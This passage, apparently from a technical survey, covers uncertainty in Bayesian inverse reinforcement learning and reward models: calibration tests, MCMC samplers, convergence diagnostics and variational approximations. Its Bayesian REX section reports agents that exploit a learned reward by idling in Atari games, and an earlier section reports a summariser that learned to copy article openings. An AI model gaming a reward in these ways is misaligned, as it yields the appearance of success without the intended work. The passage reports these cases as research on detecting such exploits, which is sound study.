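Bajgar and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 100 random grid worlds, where 90% intervals from their slow reference sampler contained the true reward in 89% of states. Rare events are much harder to check. A bound that holds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of never failing in 100 worlds, and one that holds only 98% of the time has a 13% chance. Brown and Niekum's 0.99 bound on policy loss never failed in 200 worlds, but a bound that held only 98.5% of the time would also pass that test about one time in twenty.

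### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, the method that Talts and colleagues introduced, checks intervals of every width at once. For Bayesian IRL it would work like this:

1. Draw a reward function $\tilde R$ from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from $\tilde R$ with the assumed demonstrator.
3. Run the inference algorithm on them to get $L$ posterior samples $R_1,\dots,R_L$.
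4. Pick a number $f(R)$ that one can calculate from a reward function, such as how much better one path is than another. Count how many samples have a lower value than $\tilde R$ does. This count is the rank, from 0 to $L$.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is correct, the histogram is flat apart from random variation, because the true reward function, given only the demonstrations, is itself a random draw from the exact posterior. It is one of $L+1$ draws from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any position in the order.

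The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the samples, so ranks pile up at both ends. If it is too wide, they pile up in the middle. If the samples are too low on average, the ranks are too high. Talts and colleagues tested an automatic variational method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, on a linear regression. The histogram clearly showed that the method's estimate of the slope was badly wrong.

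The number of runs needed depends on the size of the error. With 99 samples per run and the ranks grouped into ten bins, a normal posterior with half the correct standard deviation puts about 26% of ranks in each outer bin instead of 10%, which is obvious after 200 runs. But the certificate in the last section's example went wrong when the standard deviation was only 9% too small. That error puts about 12% of ranks in each outer bin, and seeing it clearly takes roughly 750 runs. If each run requires solving thousands of planning problems, the whole test requires solving millions, although the runs can be done in parallel.

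Each sample from a Markov chain resembles the one before, which also piles up ranks at the ends and can make a correct sampler look overconfident. Talts and colleagues deal with this by keeping only widely spaced samples. If the ranks still pile up, the chain is probably failing to explore the whole posterior.

The original test also misses a serious fault. An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations and returns samples from the prior still produces a flat histogram for every reward. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by letting $f$ depend on the data as well as the reward. It mainly recommends using the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data under each candidate. The true reward function usually explains its own demonstrations better than a random draw from the prior does, so its rank is too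 high and the test detects the fault.

One test of this used a small model with two unknown numbers and three observations. When the algorithm ignored all the data, checking the likelihood exposed the error after a handful of simulations. When it ignored one of the three observations, this took about 20. Ignoring one observation out of twenty was hard to detect from the overall likelihood even after 1,000 simulations, though checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone exposed the error fairly quickly. For any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity provably fails the test, but the general recipe for constructing that quantity requires the correct posterior. In practice, one has to guess which quantities to try.

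A sampler can also pass on average but fail on the data set at hand. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the inference works given the observed data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) tries to both detect and correct badly calibrated intervals.

### Which quantity to test

The reward of each state or response is usually a poor quantity to test. For example, human data may contain no information about the overall level of the rewards, in which case the posterior for that level is the same as the prior. In a simulation, the true level is drawn from that same prior, so the posterior's intervals automatically have the right coverage. With a real person, the width of those intervals would reflect only the designer's assumptions.

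In an ensemble, the members' arbitrary offsets also distort the spread of the raw scores, so it is better to test calibration on the difference between two responses' scores. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) similarly measures each reward relative to the average of a group of responses, using an ensemble of language models whose probabilities encode rewards.

Accurate intervals for each reward are not enough for planning, because a plan's return is the sum of many rewards and its uncertainty depends on how their errors are correlated. For a path through ten states, where each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the total is 3.2 if the errors are independent and 10 if the same error affects every state. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that was right about each of two unknown numbers but ignored the correlation between them. The posterior passed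 the calibration test for each number separately but failed it for their sum, difference and product.

Calibration is therefore best tested on the quantity that the decision uses. A cautious planner needs accurate intervals for the returns of the policies it compares, measured against a fixed baseline. An owner who wants a certificate needs accurate intervals for regret (the policy loss defined earlier), measured on a fixed scale. Both tests should use the environment where the robot will work, because differences between reward functions that have no effect in training can matter elsewhere. Bajgar and colleagues also check intervals for the expert's action probabilities, which potential shaping leaves unchanged.

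### What simulated worlds leave out

All these tests draw their data from the model that the algorithm assumes, so passing them validates the computation but not the prior or the assumed human behaviour. The lawn robot would pass because every simulated walker would fit one of its two candidates, although the real walker fitted neither. Researchers can simulate a demonstrator who behaves differently from the one they assume, as Brown and Niekum did, but this covers only the mistakes they think of.

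A posterior predictive check uses real data instead. The robot draws reward functions from its posterior, simulates new behaviour from each, and compares this with what the person did. The lawn robot would simulate about 219 detours in 300 walks, but the person made 180. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this is one of the few checks that can detect misspecification, but that a failure may also come from inaccurate inference. The result also depends on what is compared. If the robot could also adjust $\beta$, it would estimate a value near 0.4, predict the right number of detours and pass. It would fail only if the check also compared whether the detours fell on wet days.

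### Predicting held-out human choices

With real people, the most common test is to set aside some of their choices and see how well the model predicts them. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by stated probability, and averages the gap between stated and observed:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

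Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar y_m$ is the share that came true. If 60 of 100 predictions made with 70% probability come true, and 85 of 100 made with 90% probability come true, the ECE is 0.075.

The order of the items in each comparison can invalidate a calibration test on preference data. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for instance, stores every comparison with the preferred item second. If we binned these comparisons by the predicted probability that the second item wins, it would win 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicted. *RewardUQ* avoids this by including each comparison in both orders.

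A reward model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't separate the comparisons it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model always gives its preferred response a 60% chance, and people agree with it in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Its ECE is zero, but its probabilities don't show which 400 it got wrong. If people agreed with it 90% of the time in half of the comparisons and 30% of the time in the other half, a second model that gave those same responses 90% and 30% chances would also have an ECE of zero. The second model would have a better log score, −0.47 compared with −0.67.

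The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends training reward models with proper scoring rules on graded preferences, because the usual training data give a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

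Held-out actions from demonstrations can be scored in the same way. In the Atari game Pong, Bajgar and colleagues' method earned about as many points (19.7) as behaviour cloning (19.1), which copies actions without inferring rewards. But its log score on held-out expert actions was much better, at −2.1 against −14.8. So playing well is little evidence that a method's probabilities are accurate.

### Ignorance or disagreement

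Even a proper score cannot always show whether the *epistemic* part of the uncertainty is right. With one label per comparison, the model that always predicts 60% gets the same ECE, log score and Brier score whether people split 60 to 40 on every comparison, or are unanimous on every comparison and the model is right about 600 and wrong about 400. In the first case, there is nothing more to learn. Similarly, an ensemble whose members all predict 60% indicates no epistemic uncertainty. It makes the same average prediction as an ensemble in which 60% of members are certain of one response and 40% are certain of the other, which indicates the maximum possible for that average.

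Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe the same problem with a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Their solution is to ask a second doctor. In the preference example, two independent judges agree with each other 52% of the time if every comparison splits people 60 to 40, and always if people are unanimous. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 when the judges side with the model, the epistemic variance is

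$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = P(Y_1=Y_2=1) - P(Y_1=1)\,P(Y_2=1)$$

This is $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$ in the first case and $0.60 - 0.36 = 0.24$ in the second. One can compare this difference with the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities. The difference is an average over all comparisons that received the same prediction, so it can't measure the model's uncertainty about any single one.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) turns this idea into a training method. The model learns to predict both answers and can use the first when predicting the second. If the first answer improves that prediction, the model had not already learned how people would answer.

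Held-out labels can only test how well a model predicts what people choose, which may differ from what they want. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project, based on 60,000 human comparisons, in which a summarising model learned simply to copy the opening sentences of articles. The researchers thought labellers under time pressure had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model that also favoured copying would predict held-out labels well, and a second hurried labeller would probably agree with the first.

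### A model in place of the human

To avoid the noise in human labels, Gleave and Irving used a reward model as the labeler. They trained this model, the oracle, on a full set of human comparisons of summaries. They then trained an ensemble on a smaller set of comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. Because they knew the true probability behind every label, they could calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the ensemble's probabilities match the oracle's.

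They then ranked the comparisons by how much the ensemble members disagreed, ranked them again by actual error, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the ensemble is always more uncertain where it is more wrong, and 0 means there is no such tendency. The highest value they found was 0.36, although the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human labels.

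This design requires a large set of human data and treats another reward model, the oracle, as the truth. The reward models that Gleave and Irving trained on the full data matched 61% to 65% of human labels on held-out comparisons from the main data set, partly because people disagree with each other. If the oracle and the ensemble share a mistake, such as favouring long summaries, the test counts the mistake as correct.

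Rank correlation also would not change if every standard deviation were divided by ten. A good result therefore supports using an ensemble to choose questions, but not to decide when to stop asking them.

Nor should anyone expect a correlation of 1. Menet and colleagues prove this for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted variance and squared error. Even if the predicted variances are exactly right, each error is a single random draw, so some uncertain predictions will be accurate by luck. If the errors are normal and the predicted variances have mean $m$ and variance $V$ across the test cases, the correlation is

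$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{V}{3V + 2m^2}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.577$$

The limit is 0.45 when the variances differ from case to case by about as much as their mean, and close to zero when they are nearly equal. It doesn't apply directly to Gleave and Irving's 0.36, which comes from a different correlation and measure of error.

### Answers that a program can check

Calibration can be tested on tasks where a program can calculate the true reward, such as writing code that must pass tests or solving arithmetic problems. Menet and colleagues used molecule design, where fixed programs score each molecule for how well it should bind to a target, how suitable it is as a drug and how easy it is to make. On three targets, the correlation between their ensemble's variance and its squared error was between 0.47 and 0.50. They describe the ensemble as near-optimally calibrated, but the correlation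 shows only that the variance tends to be higher where the error is larger. It would be the same if every variance were ten times too small, so testing whether the variances are the right size would require coverage or a log score.

Checkable answers have two advantages over human labels. A checker exposes a mistake that every ensemble member makes, provided the checker doesn't make it too. Confident errors are also easier to interpret. *RewardUQ* counts the comparisons where a model's intervals for two responses do not overlap and its ranking contradicts the label. With human labels, some of these contradictions reflect the labeller's error or unusual taste, whereas with a reliable checker they are all the model's mistakes.

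The tasks a program can check are often those where human preferences are least in doubt, so good calibration about whether code runs is weak evidence of good calibration about whether an answer is tactful or flatters the user.

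## Do Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers reach the posterior?

Most of the safety rules described so far work from a finite set of reward functions drawn from the posterior. The usual way to draw them is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a chain of samples, each made by randomly changing the previous one. A chain that ran forever would visit every reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Real chains stop after some thousands of steps and may have covered only part of the posterior by then. Mixing refers to how quickly a chain moves through the whole posterior.

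### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The basic recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. From the current reward function $R$, the sampler proposes a nearby one, $R'$, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(R'\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}\right) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(D\mid R')\,P(R')}{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}\right)$$

If it rejects the proposal, it stays at $R$ and counts $R$ again. The denominator $P(D)$ cancels out of the ratio. (This form of the rule assumes that the sampler is as likely to propose $R'$ from $R$ as the reverse.)

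In the lawn example, suppose the sampler always proposes the other candidate. From "speed only" it always moves to "lawn matters", because "lawn matters" has the higher posterior probability. From "lawn matters" it moves back with probability 0.053/0.144 = 0.37, so it stays for 2.7 steps on average. It therefore spends 2.7 of every 3.7 steps at "lawn matters", or 73%, which matches the posterior probability from Bayes' theorem.

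### PolicyWalk

The original sampler for Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir called PolicyWalk, applies this rule to a vector with one reward per state. It moves on a grid with spacing $\delta$:

1. Start from a random reward vector and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector by raising or lowering one state's reward by $\delta$.
3. Evaluate the current policy under the proposed rewards and check whether any state now has a better action.
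4. If one does, find the new optimal policy, starting the search from the old one.
5. Accept or reject the proposal, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 saves work because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards. Step 4 is short because a small change in one reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and otherwise the new policy is usually close to the old one. Still, every proposal requires at least one policy evaluation, and the computation this takes rises steeply with the number of states.

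Ramachandran and Amir checked PolicyWalk's samples in a 16-state problem. They generated many reward functions, kept those that had led the expert to the same behaviour, and plotted the rewards of two states against each other. The plot looked much like the one made from PolicyWalk's samples.

### A guarantee with narrow conditions

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) also proves that the PolicyWalk chain mixes quickly in a special case. With $N$ states and a uniform prior on rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, PolicyWalk gets within error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps, provided that $R_{\max}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

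The proviso matters because the full bound contains a factor $e^{2b}$, where

$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the proof, $b$ is the most by which the log-likelihood can differ between any two allowed reward functions. The factor $e^{2b}$ is therefore the square of the largest possible likelihood ratio. Keeping $R_{\max}$ proportional to $1/N$ holds $b$ constant, but it also means that the demonstrations can favour one reward function over another by only a fixed factor, however large the problem. And the constant can be enormous. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1/N$, $b$ is 20 and $e^{2b}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. (The proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. Putting it back doubles the bound on $b$.)

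Ramachandran and Amir argue that requiring small rewards is not really a restriction, since the rewards can be multiplied by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. That argument is enough for an agent that uses only the mean reward, but not for one that uses the spread. Shrinking the rewards while keeping $\beta$ fixed means assuming a much less reliable demonstrator, which gives a different posterior. Raising $\beta$ to compensate returns $b$ to its original value.

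Typical experiments fall far outside the theorem's useful range. Bajgar and colleagues tested samplers in a 3×3 grid world with $\beta = 3$ and a prior standard deviation of 10 for each reward. Even a uniform prior from −10 to 10 would make $b$ at least 540 in this setting. PolicyWalk's distribution after a million samples still appeared correct when compared with a different sampler's. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic for this easy problem, and it does not guarantee that the sampler will work on harder ones.

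### What slows a chain down

Different explanations of the same behaviour can form separate peaks, or modes, in the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir say the posterior typically has several modes. In their four-state problem, a high reward in any of three states explains the expert's choice, and reward functions between two of these explanations may fit that choice much worse.

Suppose the valley between two modes is $e^{-10}$ times as probable as the peak. The chain accepts a proposed step from the peak to the valley floor with probability 0.000045, so it needs about 22,000 such proposals on average before one is accepted. If each proposal takes one second of planning, that is about six hours. For an Atari game, a single planning solve takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor, according to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman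 and colleagues, 2020), so the same number of proposals would take about 25 years.

The figure of 22,000 is an underestimate, because many proposals go in other directions and a chain that reaches the floor often goes back the way it came. Smaller steps don't avoid the problem, because the chain descends more easily but turns around more often. More data can make the problem worse, because the log-likelihood is a sum over observed actions. If twice as many demonstrations still fit both explanations equally well, the valley deepens to $e^{-20}$ and the crossing takes about 485 million proposals by the same estimate.

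Sampling a posterior with a single mode can also be slow if the posterior contains a long, narrow ridge. Directions that the data cannot identify tend to produce such ridges. Suppose the demonstrations fix the difference between two rewards to within 0.1 but leave their sum uncertain by about 10. A sampler that changes one reward at a time has to take steps of about 0.1, because larger steps would change the difference by more than the data allow. A random walk needs about $k^2$ moves to get $k$ steps from its start, so moving 10 units along the ridge, or 100 steps, takes around 10,000 accepted moves.

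The number of rewards also limits the step size if the sampler changes them all at once. A 12×12 grid world, for example, can have 144 independent rewards, each with a normal posterior. If the sampler moves every reward by a random amount with the same standard deviation as the posterior, about one proposal in 60 million is accepted. With steps a fifth as large, 23% are accepted, but the sampler needs around a hundred proposals to move one standard deviation in any direction. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts the step size during the run until the acceptance rate approaches a target. This finds a reasonable step size within one mode, but a chain can reach the target rate while stuck in that mode.

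### Diagnostics, and what they miss

The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. For long chains, the statistic $\hat R$ is approximately

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W + V}{W}}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chains' means. If all the chains cover the same distribution, $V$ is close to zero and $\hat R$ is close to 1. A common refinement splits each chain in half, so that a chain that is still drifting disagrees with itself. *Using a Bayesian-Inference Approach to Calibrating Models for Simulation in Robotics* (2023) follows the usual recommendation to use samples only if this split $\hat R$ is below 1.01.

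Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that the traditional $\hat R$ fails when a distribution has heavy tails or when the chains have different variances. Two chains with the same mean would pass even if one were ten times as wide as the other. Vehtari and colleagues replace the sampled values with their ranks to fix this, and add measures of how accurately a chain estimates particular quantiles.

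The other common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which is how many independent draws would estimate an average as precisely as the chain's $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.99 and it decays geometrically, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. That may be enough to estimate a posterior mean, but the worst 1% of 50 samples is half a sample, so a 0.99 value at risk computed from this chain is almost meaningless. For this reason, the robotics paper tracks a separate effective sample size for the tails, at the 5% and 95% quantiles.

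These numbers only compare the chains with one another, so they can't detect a mode that every chain has missed. For example, a mode might hold 10% of the posterior probability but be so narrow that a chain started at a random point finds it only 2% of the time. Four chains would all miss it in 92% of runs. They would still agree closely, so $\hat R$ would be near 1, and the effective sample size might be large. If the missing mode contains the reward functions under which a plan is harmful, the average over the worst 10% of cases would be computed entirely from the wrong reward functions.

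As with calibration tests, one should run convergence diagnostics on the returns that the decision uses, because individual rewards can mix well while a plan's return does not. Suppose each chain samples every reward independently with a standard deviation of 1, but is stuck with a small shift, common to all states, that differs between chains with a standard deviation of 0.1. For any single reward, $\hat R$ is 1.005, which passes. For the total along a path through 100 states, the shifts add up and $\hat R$ is 1.41. Diagnostics on a model's weights can also fail even when the returns have mixed well. If a neural network with eight hidden units represents the rewards, one can reorder those units in 40,320 ways without changing any reward. Chains that settle on different orderings differ in their weights but not in anything a robot would do.

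Published papers vary in how they check convergence. Bajgar and colleagues report that $\hat R$ was at most 1.01 for every reward in their 3×3 grid world, and they measure speed in time per effective sample. For their larger control tasks, they give run lengths and performance but no $\hat R$. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarts its sampler whenever a new demonstration arrives, takes 200 samples after 100 warm-up steps, and generally thins them to 50, so the worst 5% would be two or three samples. Brown and colleagues describe the length, step size and thinning of their chain. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, judges convergence by how well the resulting policy matches the expert, but a chain stuck in one good mode can also produce a policy that matches well.

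### Leaving out distant states

Michini and How (2012) made an early attempt to speed up PolicyWalk in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. They observed that demonstrations often cover a small part of the environment, so they focused the sampling on states similar to those the expert visited. Each state gets a relevance between 0 and 1 based on its similarity to the demonstrated states. When the sampler picks a state whose reward it might change, it keeps that choice with probability equal to the state's relevance and otherwise picks again.

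In Michini's test on a 15×15 grid of five rooms, the original algorithm needed about 600 iterations to converge. The version with relevance was roughly ten times faster, and its policy disagreed with the expert's actions about half as often.

Part of the gain came from a "cooling schedule", which raises the acceptance ratio to a power. The power began at 25 and rose by 1 every 50 iterations. The schedule alone made the original algorithm about three times faster. It helps find one good reward function, but it changes the distribution being sampled. A normal posterior raised to the 25th power has a fifth of its original standard deviation, and a valley with $e^{-10}$ times the peak density drops to $e^{-250}$ times the peak density.

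The relevance rule creates a different problem by making the samples understate uncertainty about states far from the demonstrations. The demonstrations barely affect the rewards of these states, so the sampled values should vary as widely as the prior allows. Michini treats this variation as a flaw, complaining that the rewards "wander". With the narrower of his two relevance functions, a state one cell away from the nearest demonstrated state has a relevance of about $e^{-50}$, so in practice its reward never moves from its starting value of zero. A robot planning for the worst sample would then treat unexplored ground as certainly harmless, whereas inverse reward design needs the robot to stay uncertain about unfamiliar terrain such as lava. Michini's measure of success couldn't detect this problem because it counted mistakes only in states the expert had visited.

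### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced, keeps the whole posterior and removes the planning problem. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards only requires rearranging the equation that defines them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

ValueWalk therefore proposes Q-values, calculates the likelihood directly from them, and uses this equation to get the rewards for evaluating the prior. The prior is defined over rewards, so ValueWalk multiplies it by a Jacobian determinant to convert it to a density over Q-values.

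These calculations are simple enough to differentiate, which allows a better sampler than a random walk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current sample as a ball on a landscape whose height is minus the log of the posterior. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path, and proposes its end point as the next sample. The proposals can be far away and still probable, so the chain can move along a valley in the landscape without taking small random steps.

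Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table gives the seconds each method took per effective sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, the better sampler makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. ValueWalk's speed did not make it less accurate in the 3×3 world, where a statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods' samples for any of the nine rewards.

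Deep valleys in probability are still an obstacle. Where the probability falls by a factor of $e^{10}$, the ball faces a hill of height 10. If the mode is roughly normal in the direction of the crossing, each push again has an $e^{-10}$ chance of giving the ball enough energy to get over the hill. Each attempt takes far less compute than a planning solve, but the chain still needs about as many attempts.

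For continuous states, ValueWalk represents the Q-function with a small neural network and samples its weights. This worked on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The networks ranged from one layer of 8 units to two layers of 24, and the runs took 2 to 19 hours. The method becomes less exact with continuous states because it evaluates the prior only at chosen states and actions and, in these experiments, replaced the average over possible next states with the single one that the expert happened to reach.

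### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid Q-values altogether, but their method needs an unusual kind of data: demonstrations from earlier tasks whose reward functions are already known. They give the example of treatment goals that doctors have written in patients' notes. If task data consist of triples $(s_j, a_j, R_j)$, the estimated likelihood is

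$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

The kernels $K$ and $K'$ are bell-shaped functions that are large when their two arguments are close. The method estimates how probable an action is under a candidate $R$ from what earlier experts with similar reward functions did.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on reward functions that explain the behaviour as well as the true one does. The proof assumes that the earlier tasks cover the space of reward functions and that both the new and the earlier data grow without limit. It applies to the exact posterior under the estimated likelihood, and doesn't show that a sampler reaches that posterior or how fast the posterior concentrates.

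The experiments had far less coverage than the theorem assumes. In a 5×5 grid world, the method inferred 25 rewards with the help of only three earlier tasks. It put the highest reward in the correct corner but got the rewards of some other states wrong. For a candidate far from all three tasks, the formula gives almost all the weight to the nearest one and roughly copies that task's behaviour.

Mandyam and colleagues therefore switch to reward functions that are weighted sums of a few features. They used two features in a 10×10 grid world and three in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where a neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into the three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated actions, their samples led to treatment policies comparable to or better than those from a faster approximate method. They count a posterior as better when it is more concentrated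 near the true weights. Greater concentration is good if it is justified, but here the posterior's width also depends on the chosen kernel width.

### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, reaches the largest problems. It learns from ranked demonstrations instead of individual actions, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to their total rewards. A neural network first learns 64 features $\phi(s)$ from the video frames of a game. The network is then frozen, and the reward is $w^\top\phi(s)$. If $\Phi_i$ is the sum of the features over demonstration $i$, the likelihood that someone prefers demonstration $j$ is

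$$P(j \succ i \mid w) = \sigma\big(\beta\, w^\top(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)\big)$$

The sampler computes each $\Phi_i$ once. Each proposal then takes only 64 multiplications per demonstration, with no planning or pass through the network. With 12 demonstrations (66 pairs), the sampler produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL, at ten hours per sample, would have needed more than a century.

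But the 100,000 samples are not independent. The chain moves over a sphere of weight vectors of length 1, and in most games each proposal changed every weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the chain accepted every proposal, successive samples would have a correlation of 0.9992 in a direction that the rankings leave unconstrained. A run of 200,000 steps with the first 5,000 discarded would then be equivalent to about 77 independent draws, and the worst 5% would be about four of them. The chain mixes faster in directions that the rankings constrain, because it has less distance to cover. Brown and colleagues used steps ten times as large in one game, Seaquest. By the same calculation, those steps could give roughly 7,000 independent draws.

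The method's speed comes with two limitations. First, it needs demonstrations of varying quality. In 6×6 grid worlds with 30 perfect demonstrations, its policy loss was 0.034, compared with 0.006 for standard Bayesian IRL. With 30 ranked random demonstrations, its loss was 0.006. Second, its samples don't capture uncertainty about the features, a limitation it shares with ensemble heads on a frozen language model.

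Brown and colleagues tested the posterior on agents that exploit a learned reward by doing nothing and surviving for a very long time. In the shooting game Beam Rider, such an agent had a predicted mean return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best agent that actually played, but its 5% quantile was −1,557, so a cautious rule would have rejected it. In Seaquest, the idle agent's true score was zero, but its predicted mean was 2,472 and its 5% quantile was 843, compared with about 56 and 25 for the best agents that played.

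Slow mixing is an unlikely explanation because the chain took larger steps in that game. More probably, almost every reward function that fitted the 12 demonstrations rewarded the agent for staying alive, since no demonstration showed an agent surviving without playing. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of idling and ran the chain again, the idle agent's predicted mean fell to −322.

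## How much uncertainty do faster variational methods lose?

Bajgar and colleagues found that an older method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes on the three control tasks where ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior.

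### What the approximation leaves out

"Close" usually means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximation $q$ to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(R) - \log P(R \mid D)\big]$$

The posterior contains the unknown denominator $P(D)$, but that is the same for every $q$. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain, one can therefore maximise a quantity that leaves it out, the evidence lower bound:

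$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(D \mid R)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(R)\big)$$

The first term favours reward functions that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior.

Blei and colleagues note that this objective generally makes the variance too small. The KL divergence is an average over $q$, so it is large if $q$ covers regions where the posterior is nearly zero, but barely rises if $q$ omits an unlikely region. For the earlier posterior with a 1% chance of disaster, an approximation that omits the disaster has a divergence of only 0.01.

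Many variational methods also lose uncertainty by treating correlated unknowns as independent. On the last section's narrow ridge, the difference between two rewards was known to within 0.1 but their sum only to within about 10, so each reward has a standard deviation of about 5. The independent normal approximation with the lowest KL divergence gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.1, and its 90% intervals would contain the true value less than 3% of the time. Setting both standard deviations to 5 would correct these intervals but raise the standard deviation of the difference from 0.1 to 7.

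*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that any approximation that treats the unknowns as independent can match at most one of three properties of a correlated posterior: the variances of the unknowns, their precisions (for a normal distribution, one over the variance of each unknown when all the others are known), or the overall volume of the distribution.

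### AVRIL: one Q-function for every reward

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL, a method designed for settings such as intensive care, where a learner has only past records and can't experiment on patients. AVRIL trains two neural networks together, a reward network that outputs a mean and a variance for each reward and a Q-network that outputs a single Q-value for each state and action.

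An exact ELBO would need a different Q-function for every reward function that $q$ covers, and so a planning problem for each. AVRIL uses one Q-function for all of them. Along a demonstration, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ is the reward that this Q-function implies, and AVRIL requires it to be probable under the reward network. Both networks maximise

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\Big[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

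where $\pi_Q$ is the Boltzmann formula and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the single Q-function "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one particular reward function.

With this shortcut, only the last two terms contain the reward network. The KL term pulls the network's variance towards the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, while the $\lambda$ term pushes the distribution towards a narrow peak around the implied reward. If the implied reward equals the mean, the best variance is $(1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2$, or zero once $\lambda$ reaches 1. The number of demonstrations does not affect this variance, because ten visits to a state add ten copies of both terms. In practice the implied rewards for a state can vary, which widens the distribution, but the width still depends heavily on a number the user picks.

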